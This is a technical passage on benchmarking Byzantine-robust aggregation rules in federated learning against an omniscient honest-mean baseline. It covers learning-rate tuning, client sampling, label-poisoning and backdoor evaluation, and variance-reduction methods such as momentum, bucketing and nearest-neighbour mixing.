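Using the same learning rate for every rule keeps the comparison simple. The sample configuration in *ByzFL* does this for the median and the trimmed mean, starting at 0.1 and reducing the rate twice. But a shared rate usually favors the rule it was tuned for. The measured gap between the omniscient baseline and the robust rules is too large if the experimenter tuned the rate for the baseline, and too small if they tuned it for a new robust rule.

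An attack can look harmful only because of the learning rate. In the running example with five clients, the inner-product attack with a factor of 0.1 turns the plain mean into exactly 0.78 times the honest mean in every round, so the undefended server trains just as the omniscient rule would with a learning rate 22% lower. Dividing the rate by 0.78 cancels the attack's effect completely. A rule whose output points the right way but is too short, like the trimmed mean in the code example above, would also gain from a higher rate.

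So there is a good case for tuning each rule separately, the omniscient rule included. The danger lies in tuning for each attack as well. Suppose a rule reaches the following accuracies:

| Learning rate | Under attack A | Under attack B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 80% | 50% |
| 0.01 | 60% | 70% |

If the experimenter picks the best learning rate for each attack, the worst result is 70%. A real server must set its learning rate before it knows the attack, and can guarantee at most 60%, using a rate of 0.01. The experimenter should therefore find the worst result for each learning rate across all attacks, then pick the rate whose worst result is highest. Attacks don't affect the omniscient rule, so its learning rate needs only one search.

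A shared learning rate still makes sense for measurements within a round, since the distance from the honest mean at a given model doesn't depend on the rate. For the final gap, I would trust results with separately tuned rates more, as long as the search covered the same values for every rule and used validation data instead of the test set.

### Rounds with sampled clients

With client sampling, the share of Byzantine clients varies from round to round. Maric and Abbas (2026), in *Temporal Exposure to Byzantine Vulnerability Under Intermittent Participation in Federated Learning*, work out how often this goes wrong. If the server draws k of n clients at random, the number f_t of Byzantine clients in the round follows the hypergeometric distribution:

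$$P(f_t=i)=\frac{\binom{f}{i}\binom{n-f}{k-i}}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

Let n = 150 and f = 15, so that a tenth of all clients are Byzantine. In a draw of 10 clients, the probability that at least half are Byzantine is about 0.00095. Over 500 independent rounds, the probability that this happens at least once is 1 − (1 − 0.00095)^500, or about 38%. No rule can guarantee anything in such a round. Maric and Abbas stress that training need not fail as a result, since the outcome depends on what the Byzantine clients send and on the state of the model.

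Larger draws solve the problem quickly. For the same 150 clients, Allouah and colleagues calculate that the server should draw at least 26 per round, and they set the rule to tolerate 11 Byzantine clients among them. They want a 99% probability that the number of Byzantine clients drawn stays within this tolerance in all 500 rounds. Their printed condition requires a tolerance of 12, but it rests on a general bound. Under the exact distribution, a tolerance of 9 is enough, with a probability of 99.6%.

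The tolerance limits how good the rule can be. With 26 clients and a tolerance of 11, the smallest possible κ is 11/(26 − 22) = 2.75. With a tolerance of 9 it is 1.13, and with all 150 clients in every round it is 0.125. An average round contains only 2.6 Byzantine clients, so a trimmed mean with a tolerance of 9 discards many honest values as a precaution. Part of its gap to the omniscient rule therefore comes from sampling clients, and the experimenter can measure that part by repeating the run with full participation.

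When each round samples clients, the natural choice for the omniscient rule is the mean of the gradients from the honest clients in the draw, about 23 of the 26. Drawing 26 honest clients instead would give the baseline more data than the robust rule receives. If a draw contains no honest client, the omniscient run skips the update.

This mean still differs from the mean over all of H. If the 135 honest vectors have variance V, the mean of 23 of them has an expected squared distance of

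$$\frac{V}{23}\cdot\frac{135-23}{135-1}\approx 0.036\,V$$

from the mean of all 135. Both runs have this error, so it shouldn't count against the robust rule. A simulator can compute all 135 gradients to check it, at the price of much more computation.

Client momentum also works less well when the server samples clients. With 26 of 150 clients per round, each client takes part about once in six rounds, so its running average contains gradients computed on models the server has long since replaced. Allouah and colleagues point out that methods which reuse a client's old gradients become impractical when the server samples only a small fraction of clients.

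Random draws may not be the worst case. Suppose the honest clients take part in a tenth of all rounds, because their devices are often offline, while the 15 Byzantine clients always show up. By a formula of Maric and Abbas, the Byzantine share among the participants is then around

$$\frac{15}{15+0.1\cdot 135}\approx 0.53,$$

a majority, although only a tenth of the population is Byzantine. An experiment on a deployed system should include this case. For a comparison of rules, it is cleaner to use full participation, as Li and colleagues do, or to fix the number of Byzantine clients in every draw. In any other design, the log should record f_t, so that a reader can tell a weak rule from an unlucky draw.

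### A published comparison with an oracle

Xhemrishi and colleagues include most of these references in their test of FedGT, a method that finds malicious clients by testing overlapping groups of them. Their "oracle" is the omniscient rule, and they compare it with a geometric median and with no defence. There are 15 clients, and the malicious ones shift every label in their data by one class. The table shows accuracy in per cent, and the last three columns are for runs with five malicious clients. For ISIC2019, accuracy is the share of images classified correctly in each class, averaged over the classes.

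| Dataset | Attack-free mean | Oracle | Geometric median | No defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 90.18 | 90.17 | 90.16 | 80.36 |
| CIFAR-10 | 81.66 | 80.94 | 78.52 | 49.07 |
| ISIC2019 | 61.88 | 58.87 | 52.34 | 42.64 |

On MNIST the attack lowers the undefended server's accuracy by almost 10 points, so it is strong enough to be a useful test. The geometric median comes within 0.01 points of the oracle. The standard deviations over ten runs are about 0.1, so the standard error of this gap is near 0.05, and the experiment can't distinguish the two. The attack-free mean is just as close to the oracle, so losing a third of the clients also made no measurable difference. The model is a single-layer network trained for ten rounds, and it evidently reaches about the same accuracy with 40,000 images as with 60,000.

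The other two datasets use larger networks, ResNet-18 and EfficientNet-B0, and their results differ more between columns. On CIFAR-10, the geometric median is 3.14 points below the attack-free mean. The oracle loses 0.72 of these points because it has fewer clients, and the other 2.42 are the gap between the geometric median and the oracle. The standard deviation of the geometric median is 2.43 over five runs, so the standard error of that gap is about 1.1. The gap is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

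On ISIC2019 the omniscient gap is 6.53 points, while the difference from the attack-free mean is 9.54. The clients hold different kinds of images, so losing five of them lowers the omniscient baseline's score by 3 points. These results average only three choices of malicious clients, but they still show that the MNIST row is a poor guide to harder data.

Comparing the geometric median only with the undefended results would hide how differently it performs on MNIST and ISIC2019. It beats no defence by about 10 points on both datasets, but it matches the oracle on one and falls far short of it on the other.

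The comparison also depends on the measure. In a second experiment, the malicious clients only mislabel horses as deer. With five malicious clients on CIFAR-10, the oracle reaches 80.54% accuracy, less than one point above the geometric median's 79.67%. But the geometric median's model classifies 25.2% of horses as deer, compared with 3.7% for the oracle's model. Accuracy averages over all ten classes, so damage to one class changes it little. For a targeted attack, the gap must be measured in the quantity that the attacker is trying to change.

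In all of these attacks, the malicious clients poison the training data but otherwise follow the protocol. The table is therefore a good example of how to report baselines, but weak evidence about the geometric median's robustness to the attacks in the previous section.

### What ByzFL and Blades provide

Two open-source frameworks supply most of the code for such an experiment. One of them, *ByzFL*, includes the common aggregation rules, steps the server can apply before them, and attacks such as sign flipping and "a little is enough". A single configuration file sets the rules, attacks, seeds, data split and values of f. In two of the attacks, the simulator searches for the attack strength that moves the rule's output furthest from the honest mean. This search already computes the one-round distance, so an experimenter only has to log it.

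*ByzFL* sets the number of honest clients directly. Its sample configuration has 10 honest clients and between 1 and 4 Byzantine ones, and its data tool splits the dataset among the honest clients only. Adding Byzantine clients therefore removes no honest data, so the omniscient rule is the same as the attack-free mean. With full participation, one run of the plain mean at f = 0 gives the baseline for every f.

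The framework's summary score takes the highest test accuracy that the rule reaches at any point in training under each attack, then reports the lowest of these values. Using the worst attack is right, but using the best point in training favours rules with unstable training, since a model that peaks at 85% and then collapses to 20% still scores 85%. Choosing that point by test accuracy also makes the score optimistic. At the very least, experimenters should score the omniscient run the same way and report the final accuracy alongside the score.

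*Blades* divides the data among all clients, including those that turn malicious. In Li and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments with 60 clients, the honest clients hold all 50,000 images when no client is malicious, but only 30,000 when 40% are. The accuracy curves start from the attack-free mean, so part of any decline as the malicious share grows comes from the lost data.

An example configuration in *Blades* defines a standard grid of 12 runs, which combine 0 or 5 malicious clients, the plain mean or the median, and three attack settings. The grid includes the attack-free mean (the plain mean with 0 malicious clients) and the undefended mean (the plain mean with 5), but not the omniscient baseline.

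One can add the missing run without touching the server, by writing an "attack" in which every malicious client sends the honest mean m. The plain mean then gives

$$\frac{(n-f)\,m+f\,m}{n}=m,$$

so the server follows the omniscient rule exactly. *Blades* lets an attack read the honest updates at the end of each round, which is all this requires, and its example code for "a little is enough" needs only a small change. In *ByzFL*, the same attack with a strength of zero has this effect. The average must cover only the honest clients in the current round, and the server must weight all clients equally and apply no clipping or other step before it takes the mean.

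## Reading the gap, and when the honest mean is the wrong reference

A robust rule can perform much worse than the omniscient rule, about as well, or better. Each outcome has several possible explanations, some of them unrelated to how well the robust rule handles Byzantine clients. The honest mean is also sometimes the wrong target, because a better estimate of the gradient exists or because the experimenter cares about something that the division into honest and Byzantine clients leaves out.

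### A large gap

Much of a large gap can exist before any client attacks. Running the robust rule with the same settings but no Byzantine clients shows how much. Bao and He (2022), in *BOBA*, trained a classifier on MNIST with 100 honest clients that each held only a few of the ten digits, and added 15 Byzantine clients for the attacked runs. The mean of the 100 honest clients, which is the omniscient rule for all these runs, reached 90.7%. When the Byzantine clients sent a reversed and enlarged honest mean, the coordinate-wise median reached 42.4%, a gap of 48.3 points. The median reached only 64.7% even without Byzantine clients, so 26 of those points came from using it on such data.

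If all clients hold similar data, a trimmed mean should nearly match the omniscient rule when nobody attacks. A large gap in that case suggests that a setting differs between the two runs or that the learning rate suits only one of the rules. A gap that appears only under attack, and persists across several seeds with each rule tuned separately, is probably real.

Reporting the worst of several attacks is good practice, but it inflates the gap slightly. Suppose final accuracy varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, and the experimenter averages five seeds per attack. Each average has a standard error of 0.22 points. With seven attacks, the lowest average lies about 0.3 points below their common mean, so even a rule that matched the omniscient one would seem to trail it by about 0.3 points. Rerunning the worst attack with fresh seeds removes this bias.

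### No gap

A tie may only mean that the attack was weak. In the same experiments, the "a little is enough" attack left the undefended plain mean at 90.9%, slightly above the omniscient rule. By the formula Bao and He used, the Byzantine clients sent the honest mean shifted by only about 0.18 standard deviations, which moved the plain mean by about 0.02 standard deviations.

This attack even helped some rules. Krum's accuracy rose from 42.4% without Byzantine clients to 89.7% with them, probably because Krum outputs one of the vectors it receives, and 15 of these now lay very close to the honest mean. Someone who saw only the 89.7% would conclude that Krum nearly matches the omniscient rule on heterogeneous data.

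An easy task can also hide differences, as MNIST did in the FedGT comparison. Even on a harder task, a gap near zero needs an error bar as much as a large gap does. With a standard deviation of 0.5 points and five seeds per rule, the difference between two averages has a standard error of about 0.32 points. A measured gap of 0.1 points is then compatible with a range from a 0.6-point lead to a 0.8-point deficit. Using the same seeds for both rules can narrow this range because the paired runs then share some of their randomness.

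### Why a robust rule can finish ahead

Small leads over the omniscient rule are usually noise. In one of Bao and He's MNIST tests, Multi-Krum reached 90.8%, 0.1 points above the omniscient rule. But a rule can also really outperform it, because the honest mean is a noisy estimate of the gradient of F_H, and F_H is itself only an estimate of the loss on new data.

The error from finite data, which the omniscient rule shares, can matter as much as the error from the attack. In a bound from *A Huber Loss Minimization Approach to Byzantine Robust Federated Learning* (Zhao, Yu and Wan, 2024), the terms for these two errors are about equal when 100 clients hold 1,000 examples each and a tenth of the clients are Byzantine.

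Even a crude rule can reduce this noise. Suppose that near a minimum the squared length of the true gradient is 0.1 and the honest mean has an expected squared error of 0.1. Halving the honest mean lowers the expected squared error to 0.05, with 0.025 from the remaining noise and 0.025 from the bias that halving introduces. An attack that only shortens the step can therefore improve an estimate late in training, much as a smaller learning rate would.

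If a rule beats the honest mean by more than the noise, the experimenter can run it on the honest gradients alone. If it still wins, the advantage comes from clipping, trimming or weighting and doesn't depend on Byzantine clients. The experimenter can also compare the two rules' values of F_H on the training data. If the rule with better test accuracy has the higher F_H, it has probably found a model that generalises better. If it has the lower F_H, it has optimised the omniscient rule's own objective more efficiently, perhaps because of its learning rate.

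### Heavy-tailed gradients

A robust rule has the best chance of a real advantage over the honest mean when gradients have heavy tails, with extreme values much more common than under a normal distribution. Suppose the population gradient in some coordinate is 1. Each honest client sends 1 with probability 99%, and 101 or −99 with probability 0.5% each. The variance is 100, so the mean of ten honest gradients has an expected squared error of 10. All of this error comes from rounds in which at least one client sends an extreme value, which is roughly one round in ten.

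The median of the same ten values is exactly 1 unless at least five are extreme in the same direction, which happens in fewer than one round in 100 million. The clipped mean in *The poison of dimensionality* (2024), which is centred clipping around zero, also works well, with an expected squared error of about 0.1 when the limit is 10. This example has no Byzantine clients for the omniscient rule to remove, and the rule keeps the extreme honest values that cause the error.

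The shape of the tail matters. Suppose the extreme value is always 101 and occurs with probability 1%, while all other values are 1. The population gradient is then 2. The median still outputs 1 in almost every round, so its squared error stays at 1 however many clients take part. The honest mean's expected squared error is 9.9 with ten clients but only 0.099 with 1,000. This is why Zhao and colleagues describe the geometric median as robust but not consistent, even without an attack. Their own rule treats nearby vectors as the mean would and distant ones as the geometric median would, but their proofs assume light tails.

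There is little direct evidence for the heavy-tail argument. *Median-of-Means for Nash Equilibrium Seeking in Heavy-Tailed Games* (2026) uses noise with infinite variance, but it concerns games in which each player follows the gradient of its own cost function. The attack corrupts each gradient sample with a fixed probability, adding a value of size 100 whose sign is opposite to that of the true gradient. Median-of-means, which averages the samples in groups and takes the median of the group averages, converged faster than clipping when the probability was 10% and performed similarly at 30%. The experiment compares the two robust estimates only with each other, so it does not show that either would beat the mean of the uncorrupted gradients.

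An experimenter can settle the question for a particular model by replaying rounds from a checkpoint, as described earlier. If the robust rule's output is closer on average to the full-data gradient than the honest mean is, heavy tails are a plausible explanation for the rule's lead.

### When the plain mean beats the robust rules

The plain mean is the usual example of a rule that fails, because a single client can shift it to any value. Peng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks*, show that the mean can outperform the robust rules if attackers can change only their labels. In their setting, a poisoned client may flip any share of its labels but otherwise follows the protocol. All clients use momentum, and the objective is F_H.

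Let ξ be the largest distance between an honest client's full-data gradient and ∇F_H, and let A be the same distance for the poisoned clients. A Byzantine client that can send any vector can make A arbitrarily large, but a client that only flips labels can't. In softmax regression, a linear classifier, the gradient for one example has a block for each class, and each block is the input multiplied by a number between −1 and 1. The label affects only these numbers, so the gradient is at most twice as long as the input, whatever label the client chooses.

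The effect on the plain mean follows from one line of algebra. If ḡ_B is the average of the poisoned gradients, then

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n g_i-\bar g_H=\frac fn\,(\bar g_B-\bar g_H).$$

With full-data gradients and δ = f/n, this difference has length at most δA. Peng and colleagues prove that the plain mean's lasting training error is of order δ²A². For a robust rule, they assume that the output's distance from the honest mean is at most ρ times the largest distance of any honest vector from that mean. The lasting error is then of order ρ²ξ², with the same constants as for the plain mean.

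No rule can have ρ below δ/(1 − 2δ) when at most a third of the clients are poisoned. The plain mean therefore has the better guarantee whenever A is below ξ/(1 − 2δ). With one poisoned client in ten (δ = 0.1), this limit is 1.25ξ.

If each honest client holds a different class, A is at most of the same order as ξ. For this case, Peng and colleagues give the following error orders, in units of ξ² and without constants. The FABA rule repeatedly drops the vector furthest from the current mean.

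| Rule | Order of error | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | δ² | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Trimmed mean | δ²/(1−2δ)² | 0.016 | 0.56 |
| FABA | δ²/(1−3δ)² | 0.020 | 9 |
| Centred clipping | δ | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Lower bound | δ² | 0.01 | 0.09 |

The lower bound covers every algorithm whose output does not depend on which clients are honest. Peng and colleagues note that this condition excludes "omniscient" algorithms.

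The table's entry for the trimmed mean is too favourable because it leaves out a factor in the lemma behind it, the smaller of the number of parameters and the number of honest clients. In the earlier example with 100 honest clients, each with a coordinate to itself, the trimmed mean's squared error is 0.01, about 100 times what the table's formula gives.

A smaller version of that example shows why the ranking reverses. Nine honest clients each hold a different class and send unit vectors along nine different coordinates, so the honest mean is 1/9 in every coordinate. A poisoned client whose gradient has length at most 1 does the most damage to the plain mean by sending −1/3 in every coordinate. The plain mean is then 0.067 in every coordinate, so it points in the same direction as the honest mean and is 60% as long. In each coordinate, the trimmed mean discards the −1/3 and the 1, which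 came from the only honest client with examples of that class. The remaining values are all zero, so the trimmed mean is zero and the model learns nothing.

If the poisoned client could send a vector longer than 3, it would reverse the direction of the plain mean, and the trimmed mean's output of zero would be better. The plain mean's advantage depends on both the limit on the attack and the heterogeneity of the honest clients.

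Peng and colleagues tested ten clients, one of them poisoned, on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Their most detailed results are for a two-layer network on MNIST, where the poisoned client relabelled digit b as 9 − b. Smaller values of the parameter β spread the digits less evenly across clients. The comparison includes LFighter, a defence against label flipping that discards small, dense clusters of gradients. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

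| β | Labels flipped | Plain mean | Centred clipping | FABA | LFighter | Trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | all | 94.2 | 93.8 | 94.2 | 94.4 | 93.7 |
| 0.1 | all | 83.3 | 83.1 | 94.3 | 94.5 | 80.5 |
| 0.03 | all | 83.1 | 81.5 | 74.4 | 94.0 | 75.1 |
| 0.01 | all | 85.1 | 82.8 | 77.3 | 81.6 | 72.6 |
| 0.01 | none | 94.6 | 91.6 | 86.8 | 86.8 | 80.1 |

When the poisoned client flips all its labels, the plain mean performs best only on the most heterogeneous data. At β = 0.1 it trails LFighter by 11 points. The paper's title therefore holds under fewer conditions than it suggests.

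The last two rows also show why the plain mean won at β = 0.01. Flipping the labels lowered accuracy by 9.5 points with the plain mean and by only 7.5 with the trimmed mean. The plain mean still finished 12.5 points ahead because the trimmed mean was already 14.5 points behind without flipped labels. Each figure is a single accuracy with no measure of spread, and all rules used the same learning rate of 0.01, so the smaller differences are weak evidence.

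None of this counts against the honest mean as a target. The theorems measure error by the gradient of F_H, by which the omniscient rule has no lasting error. They show that on some data the plain mean has a better guarantee of staying near this target than rules designed to do so.

We can learn less about the omniscient rule from the experiments, because Peng and colleagues use the mean with no attacks as their baseline. In their most extreme split, each client holds all the examples of one digit. An omniscient server would exclude the poisoned client and train without its digit, which would limit its test accuracy to about 90%.

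*Topology-Independent Robustness of the Weighted Mean under Label Poisoning Attacks* (2026) finds a similar reversal when there is no server and clients exchange models with their neighbours. On highly heterogeneous data, a weighted mean can perform better if, for example, poisoned clients make up a smaller share of the whole network than of some neighbourhoods. *Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels* (2025), however, chooses which labels to flip to do the most damage to the plain mean. These flips also lowered accuracy under the median and the trimmed mean, and came close to the damage of the "a little is enough" attack. The fixed relabelling in the table is therefore a mild test of what an attacker can do with labels alone.

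### What the word "honest" leaves out

A client that mislabels its images by accident can send the same gradient as one that does so on purpose, but only the first is honest by the definition used here. Suppose four clients send 0.8, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.2, and a fifth sends −1 because of its wrong labels. The honest mean is 0.6 if the errors are accidental and 1.0 if they are deliberate. The median is 1.0 either way, so its measured error is 0.4 in the first case and 0 in the second. Where accidental errors are common, a rule that ignores such clients may train a better model than the omniscient rule.

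A Byzantine client can also hold useful data. At β = 0.01, the plain mean reached 94.4% when the poisoned client flipped a fifth of its labels, almost the same as with no flips. The other four-fifths of that client's labels were still correct, but the omniscient rule would discard those examples too. On data this heterogeneous, they could include most of the examples of some digit.

When clients hold datasets of different sizes, the honest mean depends on how the clients are weighted. Zhao and colleagues weight each client by its number of examples and define the Byzantine share as the larger of two fractions, the Byzantine clients' share of all clients and their share of all examples. If one client in ten is Byzantine and holds half the data, the Byzantine share is 50%, and the paper's guarantee fails.

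Neither equal nor size-based weighting is always more accurate. If four honest clients have 100, 100, 100 and 700 examples from the same source, and each example's gradient has variance σ², the size-weighted mean has an expected squared error of 0.001σ² and the equal-weight mean 0.00196σ². If the clients' population gradients instead differ, with variance v around a common centre, size weighting adds 0.52v to the expected squared error and equal weighting adds 0.25v. When the clients' data are similar, a robust rule that weights by size can therefore beat an omniscient rule that weights equally, even if it detects no Byzantine clients.

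For minority clients, the honest mean is often a better reference than average accuracy. Robust rules tend to discard honest clients whose data are unusual, while the honest mean keeps them. Bao and He measured this effect with no Byzantine clients present. For each rule, they compared the recall of every class (the share of its examples that the model recognises) with its recall under the plain mean, and recorded the largest drop.

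| Rule, on MNIST | Accuracy | Largest drop in recall |
|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 90.7% | – |
| Geometric median | 90.2% | 6.1 points |
| Multi-Krum | 89.3% | 20.1 points |
| Coordinate-wise median | 64.7% | 75.4 points |
| Krum | 42.4% | 93.9 points |

Multi-Krum is only 1.4 points behind in accuracy, but one digit loses 20.1 points of recall. Each digit makes up about a tenth of the test images, so this loss alone would lower accuracy by about two points. The other digits must have gained a little to offset part of it. Small values in the last column are less informative, since the largest of ten differences would be above zero even between two runs of the same rule.

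### Backdoors

A backdoor makes a model give the attacker's chosen answer whenever the input contains a trigger, such as a small pattern in a photograph, and behave normally otherwise. A standard test set contains no triggers, so a model with a backdoor can match the omniscient model's accuracy exactly.

*Do We Really Need to Design New Byzantine-robust Aggregation Rules?* (Fang, Nabavirazavi and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 30 smartphone users were the clients and the model learned to recognise their activities from sensor data. A fifth of the clients trained on extra examples with a trigger and enlarged their updates before sending them. With the plain mean, the test error was 5%, the same as without an attack, but the trigger worked on 91% of the targeted examples. With the trimmed mean, the test error was 7% and the trigger worked on 2%. The plain mean would appear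 better on test error alone, despite the backdoor.

The remedy is to apply the trigger to test examples and compare the attack's success rate with the omniscient model's. The omniscient model serves as a baseline because even an ordinary model sometimes gives the attacker's chosen answer by mistake. The test covers only triggers the experimenter knows, so a good result does not rule out other triggers.

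### The case for keeping the honest mean

Defenders of the benchmark can accept most of these objections. The population gradient would often be a better target, but nobody can compute it from finite data, whereas a simulation can compute the honest mean exactly in every round. Once the honest messages are fixed, the honest mean does not depend on the attack or the rule under test, so two research groups can compare their rules by the same standard. If they used the best-scoring rule as the benchmark instead, it would change with every dataset.

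The honest mean also gives proofs a fixed objective, F_H, which stays the same whatever the Byzantine clients send. The bounds on training error rely on this. Even Peng and colleagues, whose result favours the undefended mean, define robustness by distance from the honest mean and measure training error on F_H.

Many of the objections also suggest improvements that keep the list of honest clients, such as clipping the honest gradients, weighting them by dataset size or reporting recall for each class. Whether to include a client with badly labelled data on that list depends on what the model is for, and a paper should state the choice.

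The defence is weaker when a paper relies on a proof of closeness to the honest mean instead of a training run. In the framework of Cambus and colleagues, the centre of the covering ball has the best possible worst-case score. But in training on MNIST with similar data and no Byzantine behaviour, it took 40,000 rounds to get just past 77% accuracy, far more than the other rules needed.

### A checklist for published comparisons

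- Which clients does the reference average, and does it weight them equally or by dataset size?
- How far does the undefended plain mean fall under each attack? If it barely falls, a small gap for a robust rule means little.
- How does the robust rule perform with the same settings and no Byzantine clients?
- How many seeds are there, how much do they vary, and did every rule get the same search for its learning rate?
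- Does the gap stay small on the hardest dataset and the most heterogeneous split?
- Does the paper report results for each class, and a success rate for targeted attacks?
- Which data did the Byzantine clients hold, and does the test set include classes that only they had?
- If a rule beats the omniscient one, does it also beat the honest mean when both use only honest gradients?

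## Methods that bring a rule closer to the honest mean

A robust rule's expected squared distance from the honest mean is at most about κ(σ² + G²), where σ² is one client's sampling noise and G² the heterogeneity. The rule can therefore come closer to that mean if each honest vector is less noisy, if the honest vectors differ less, or if κ is smaller. None of this helps when an unusual honest client looks exactly like a Byzantine one. To tell them apart, the server needs more information than one vector per client, such as several clients' results for the same computation or a few trusted examples.

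### Momentum and variance reduction

A client that uses momentum sends a running average of its gradients,

$$m_t=\beta m_{t-1}+(1-\beta)g_t,$$

in which the gradient from j rounds ago has weight (1 − β)β^j. Suppose the sampling errors are independent and the model barely moves over the rounds that carry most of the weight. The noise variance of m_t is then σ²(1 − β)/(1 + β), so β = 0.9 reduces it by a factor of 19.

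In the earlier example with ten clients, two of them Byzantine, κ was 1/3, G² was 0.2 and σ² was 0.8. The trimmed mean added at most 0.3 to the omniscient rule's own error. Momentum with β = 0.9 lowers this bound to (0.2 + 0.7/19)/3 ≈ 0.08. Like larger mini-batches, momentum cannot bring it below about 0.07, the part that comes from heterogeneity. The omniscient rule's sampling error also falls, from 0.1 to about 0.005.

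A longer average also contains more outdated gradients, though old gradients stay useful for longer when the steps are smaller. The convergence theorem in *Fixing by Mixing* therefore sets β = √(1 − 24γL), where γ is the learning rate and L is the smoothness of the loss. For γL = 1/240 this gives β ≈ 0.95, and halving the learning rate raises it to about 0.97.

Variance reduction removes sampling noise in a different way. In a typical version, the client keeps an estimate v of its full-data gradient and updates it using one mini-batch B at two successive models:

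$$v_t=v_{t-1}+\nabla\ell_B(w_t)-\nabla\ell_B(w_{t-1}).$$

If the two models are close together, most of the mini-batch's sampling error cancels in the difference between their gradients. Small errors still add up, so the client occasionally computes its full-data gradient and restarts from it. Like momentum, this reduces σ² but not G², and it requires computing two gradients per round plus the occasional pass over all the data.

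Molodtsov, Medyakov and colleagues warn in *Bant* that variance reduction converges only moderately well in deep learning and tends to overfit. They tested one such method, VR MARINA, on detecting atrial fibrillation in electrocardiograms from five hospitals. Without any attack, its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was only 0.12, while Adam, a standard optimiser with no defence, reached 0.81. A score this low without attackers means that the training itself failed, perhaps because of unsuitable settings, so the result is weak evidence about robustness.

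### Bucketing

Momentum averages each client's gradients over time, whereas bucketing averages across clients. The server shuffles the n vectors, splits them into buckets of s, and applies the robust rule to the bucket averages. The average of s honest vectors has roughly 1/s of their variance, so bucketing reduces the effect of heterogeneity as well as noise. However, a single Byzantine vector can corrupt its bucket's average. In the worst case, f of the n/s averages are corrupted, so the Byzantine share is s times as high as before.

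Whether bucketing helps depends on the rule. Suppose two of 20 clients are Byzantine and the honest vectors have variance V. The coordinate-wise median has κ = 1 for both 20 vectors and 10, so buckets of two lower its bound from V to about V/2. The trimmed mean has κ = 2/16 for 20 vectors and 2/6 for 10. Its bound rises from V/8 to about V/6, so bucketing makes it slightly less accurate in the worst case.

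Bucketing also reduces the variance only on average over the shuffles. If half the honest clients send −1 and the other half +1, an unlucky shuffle can pair equal values, leaving the bucket averages as far apart as the original vectors. *Fixing by Mixing* criticises this extra randomness, which remains even if every client sends its full-data gradient.

### Nearest neighbour mixing

*Fixing by Mixing* proposes replacing bucketing with nearest neighbour mixing, which involves no random choices. The server replaces each vector it receives with the average of that vector's n − f nearest vectors, counting the vector itself. It then applies a robust rule to the n averages.

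For the gradients −6, 0.8, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.2, mixing replaces each gradient with the average of the four nearest to it, including itself. For −6, these are −6, 0.8, 1.0 and 1.0, which average −0.8. For each of the others, they are the four honest gradients, which average 1.0. The median and the trimmed mean of the mixed values both equal the honest mean, 1.0. Without mixing, the trimmed mean was 0.933.

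The same thing happens whenever every Byzantine vector is further from each honest vector than the other honest vectors are. All the honest averages then equal the honest mean and have zero variance, so any rule with a finite κ outputs exactly the honest mean. A Byzantine client can move the output away from the honest mean only by sending a vector closer to the honest ones. If it sends 0.7 instead of −6, the averages are 0.875, 0.875, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.0, and their trimmed mean is 0.958. Without mixing, the trimmed mean would be 0.933, which is further from the honest mean of 1.0.

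Mixing cannot resolve the ambiguity of the values 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1. The averages are 0, 0, 0, 0 and 0.25, and their median is still 0. If client 5 is honest, the honest mean is 0.25, and the error is as large as without mixing.

The general guarantee has a short proof. Let y_i be the average for honest client i, which sent x_i. At most f of the vectors in this average are Byzantine, and each of them takes the place of an honest vector that is at least as far from x_i. If M_i is the set of honest clients left out, then

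$$\|y_i-\bar x_H\|\;\le\;\frac{2}{n-f}\sum_{k\in M_i}\|x_k-x_i\|.$$

M_i has at most f members. Squaring this, averaging over the honest clients and writing the honest variance V_H through pairwise distances, as before, gives

$$\frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{i\in H}\|y_i-\bar x_H\|^2\;\le\;\frac{8f}{n-f}\,V_H.$$

The left-hand side is the variance of the honest averages plus the squared distance of their mean from the honest mean. The squared error of a rule with coefficient κ is at most κ + 1 times this sum, so the rule with mixing has coefficient

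$$\kappa'\;\le\;\frac{8f}{n-f}(\kappa+1).$$

With 100 clients, one of them Byzantine, mixing lowers a rule's κ from 1 to at most 0.16. With ten clients, two of them Byzantine, the formula gives an upper bound of 4, which is worse than the original κ of 1. For a rule with κ = 1, the formula guarantees an improvement only if fewer than one client in 17 is Byzantine.

In experiments, mixing helps with far larger shares of Byzantine clients. The table adds bucketing and mixing to the earlier test on heterogeneous MNIST data, with 17 clients, 4 of them Byzantine. It gives accuracy in per cent under the worst of the five attacks. All runs use client momentum with β = 0.9, and each figure is an average over five seeds.

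| Rule | Alone | With bucketing | With mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10.2 | 36.1 | 70.1 |
| Geometric median | 57.9 | 39.8 | 75.3 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 19.5 | 42.8 | 75.2 |
| Trimmed mean | 27.5 | 42.8 | 79.0 |

With bucketing, the median and the trimmed mean give identical results. Buckets of two would explain this, because they turn 17 vectors into nine, and trimming four from each end leaves only the median.

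Mixing lowers the geometric median's accuracy from 92.0% to 81.3% under "a little is enough", but its worst result improves because mixing raises accuracy under sign flipping from 57.9% to 86.3%. Each figure is the highest accuracy during training, which favours unstable runs. The baseline is the attack-free mean, at 98.0%, which is 19 points above even the best combination. Without an omniscient run, we can't tell how many of these points are due to the four clients' missing data.

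The trimmed mean's gain of more than 50 points is surprising because its κ is already the smallest possible, so mixing cannot lower it. *Fixing by Mixing* suggests that an average-case analysis might explain the gain. The earlier example shows one possible mechanism. Nine honest clients send unit vectors along different coordinates, a poisoned client sends −1/3 in every coordinate, and the trimmed mean alone outputs zero. The squared distance between two honest vectors is 2, while the squared distance between an honest vector and the poisoned one is about 2.67. Each honest vector is therefore closer to the other honest vectors than to the poisoned one, so mixing replaces it with the honest mean, and the trimmed mean then outputs that mean exactly.

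The price is computation at the server, which must compare every pair of vectors. The time grows with n²d, as it does for Krum.

### Choosing how many Byzantine clients to guard against

The trimmed mean, Krum and mixing all need a value for f. If the server guesses f̂, the smallest possible κ is f̂/(n − f − f̂) for f̂ ≥ f. With ten clients, one of them Byzantine, this minimum is 0.125 for f̂ = 1 and 0.8 for f̂ = 4. *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* shows that Krum with mixing comes within a factor of 84 of the minimum.

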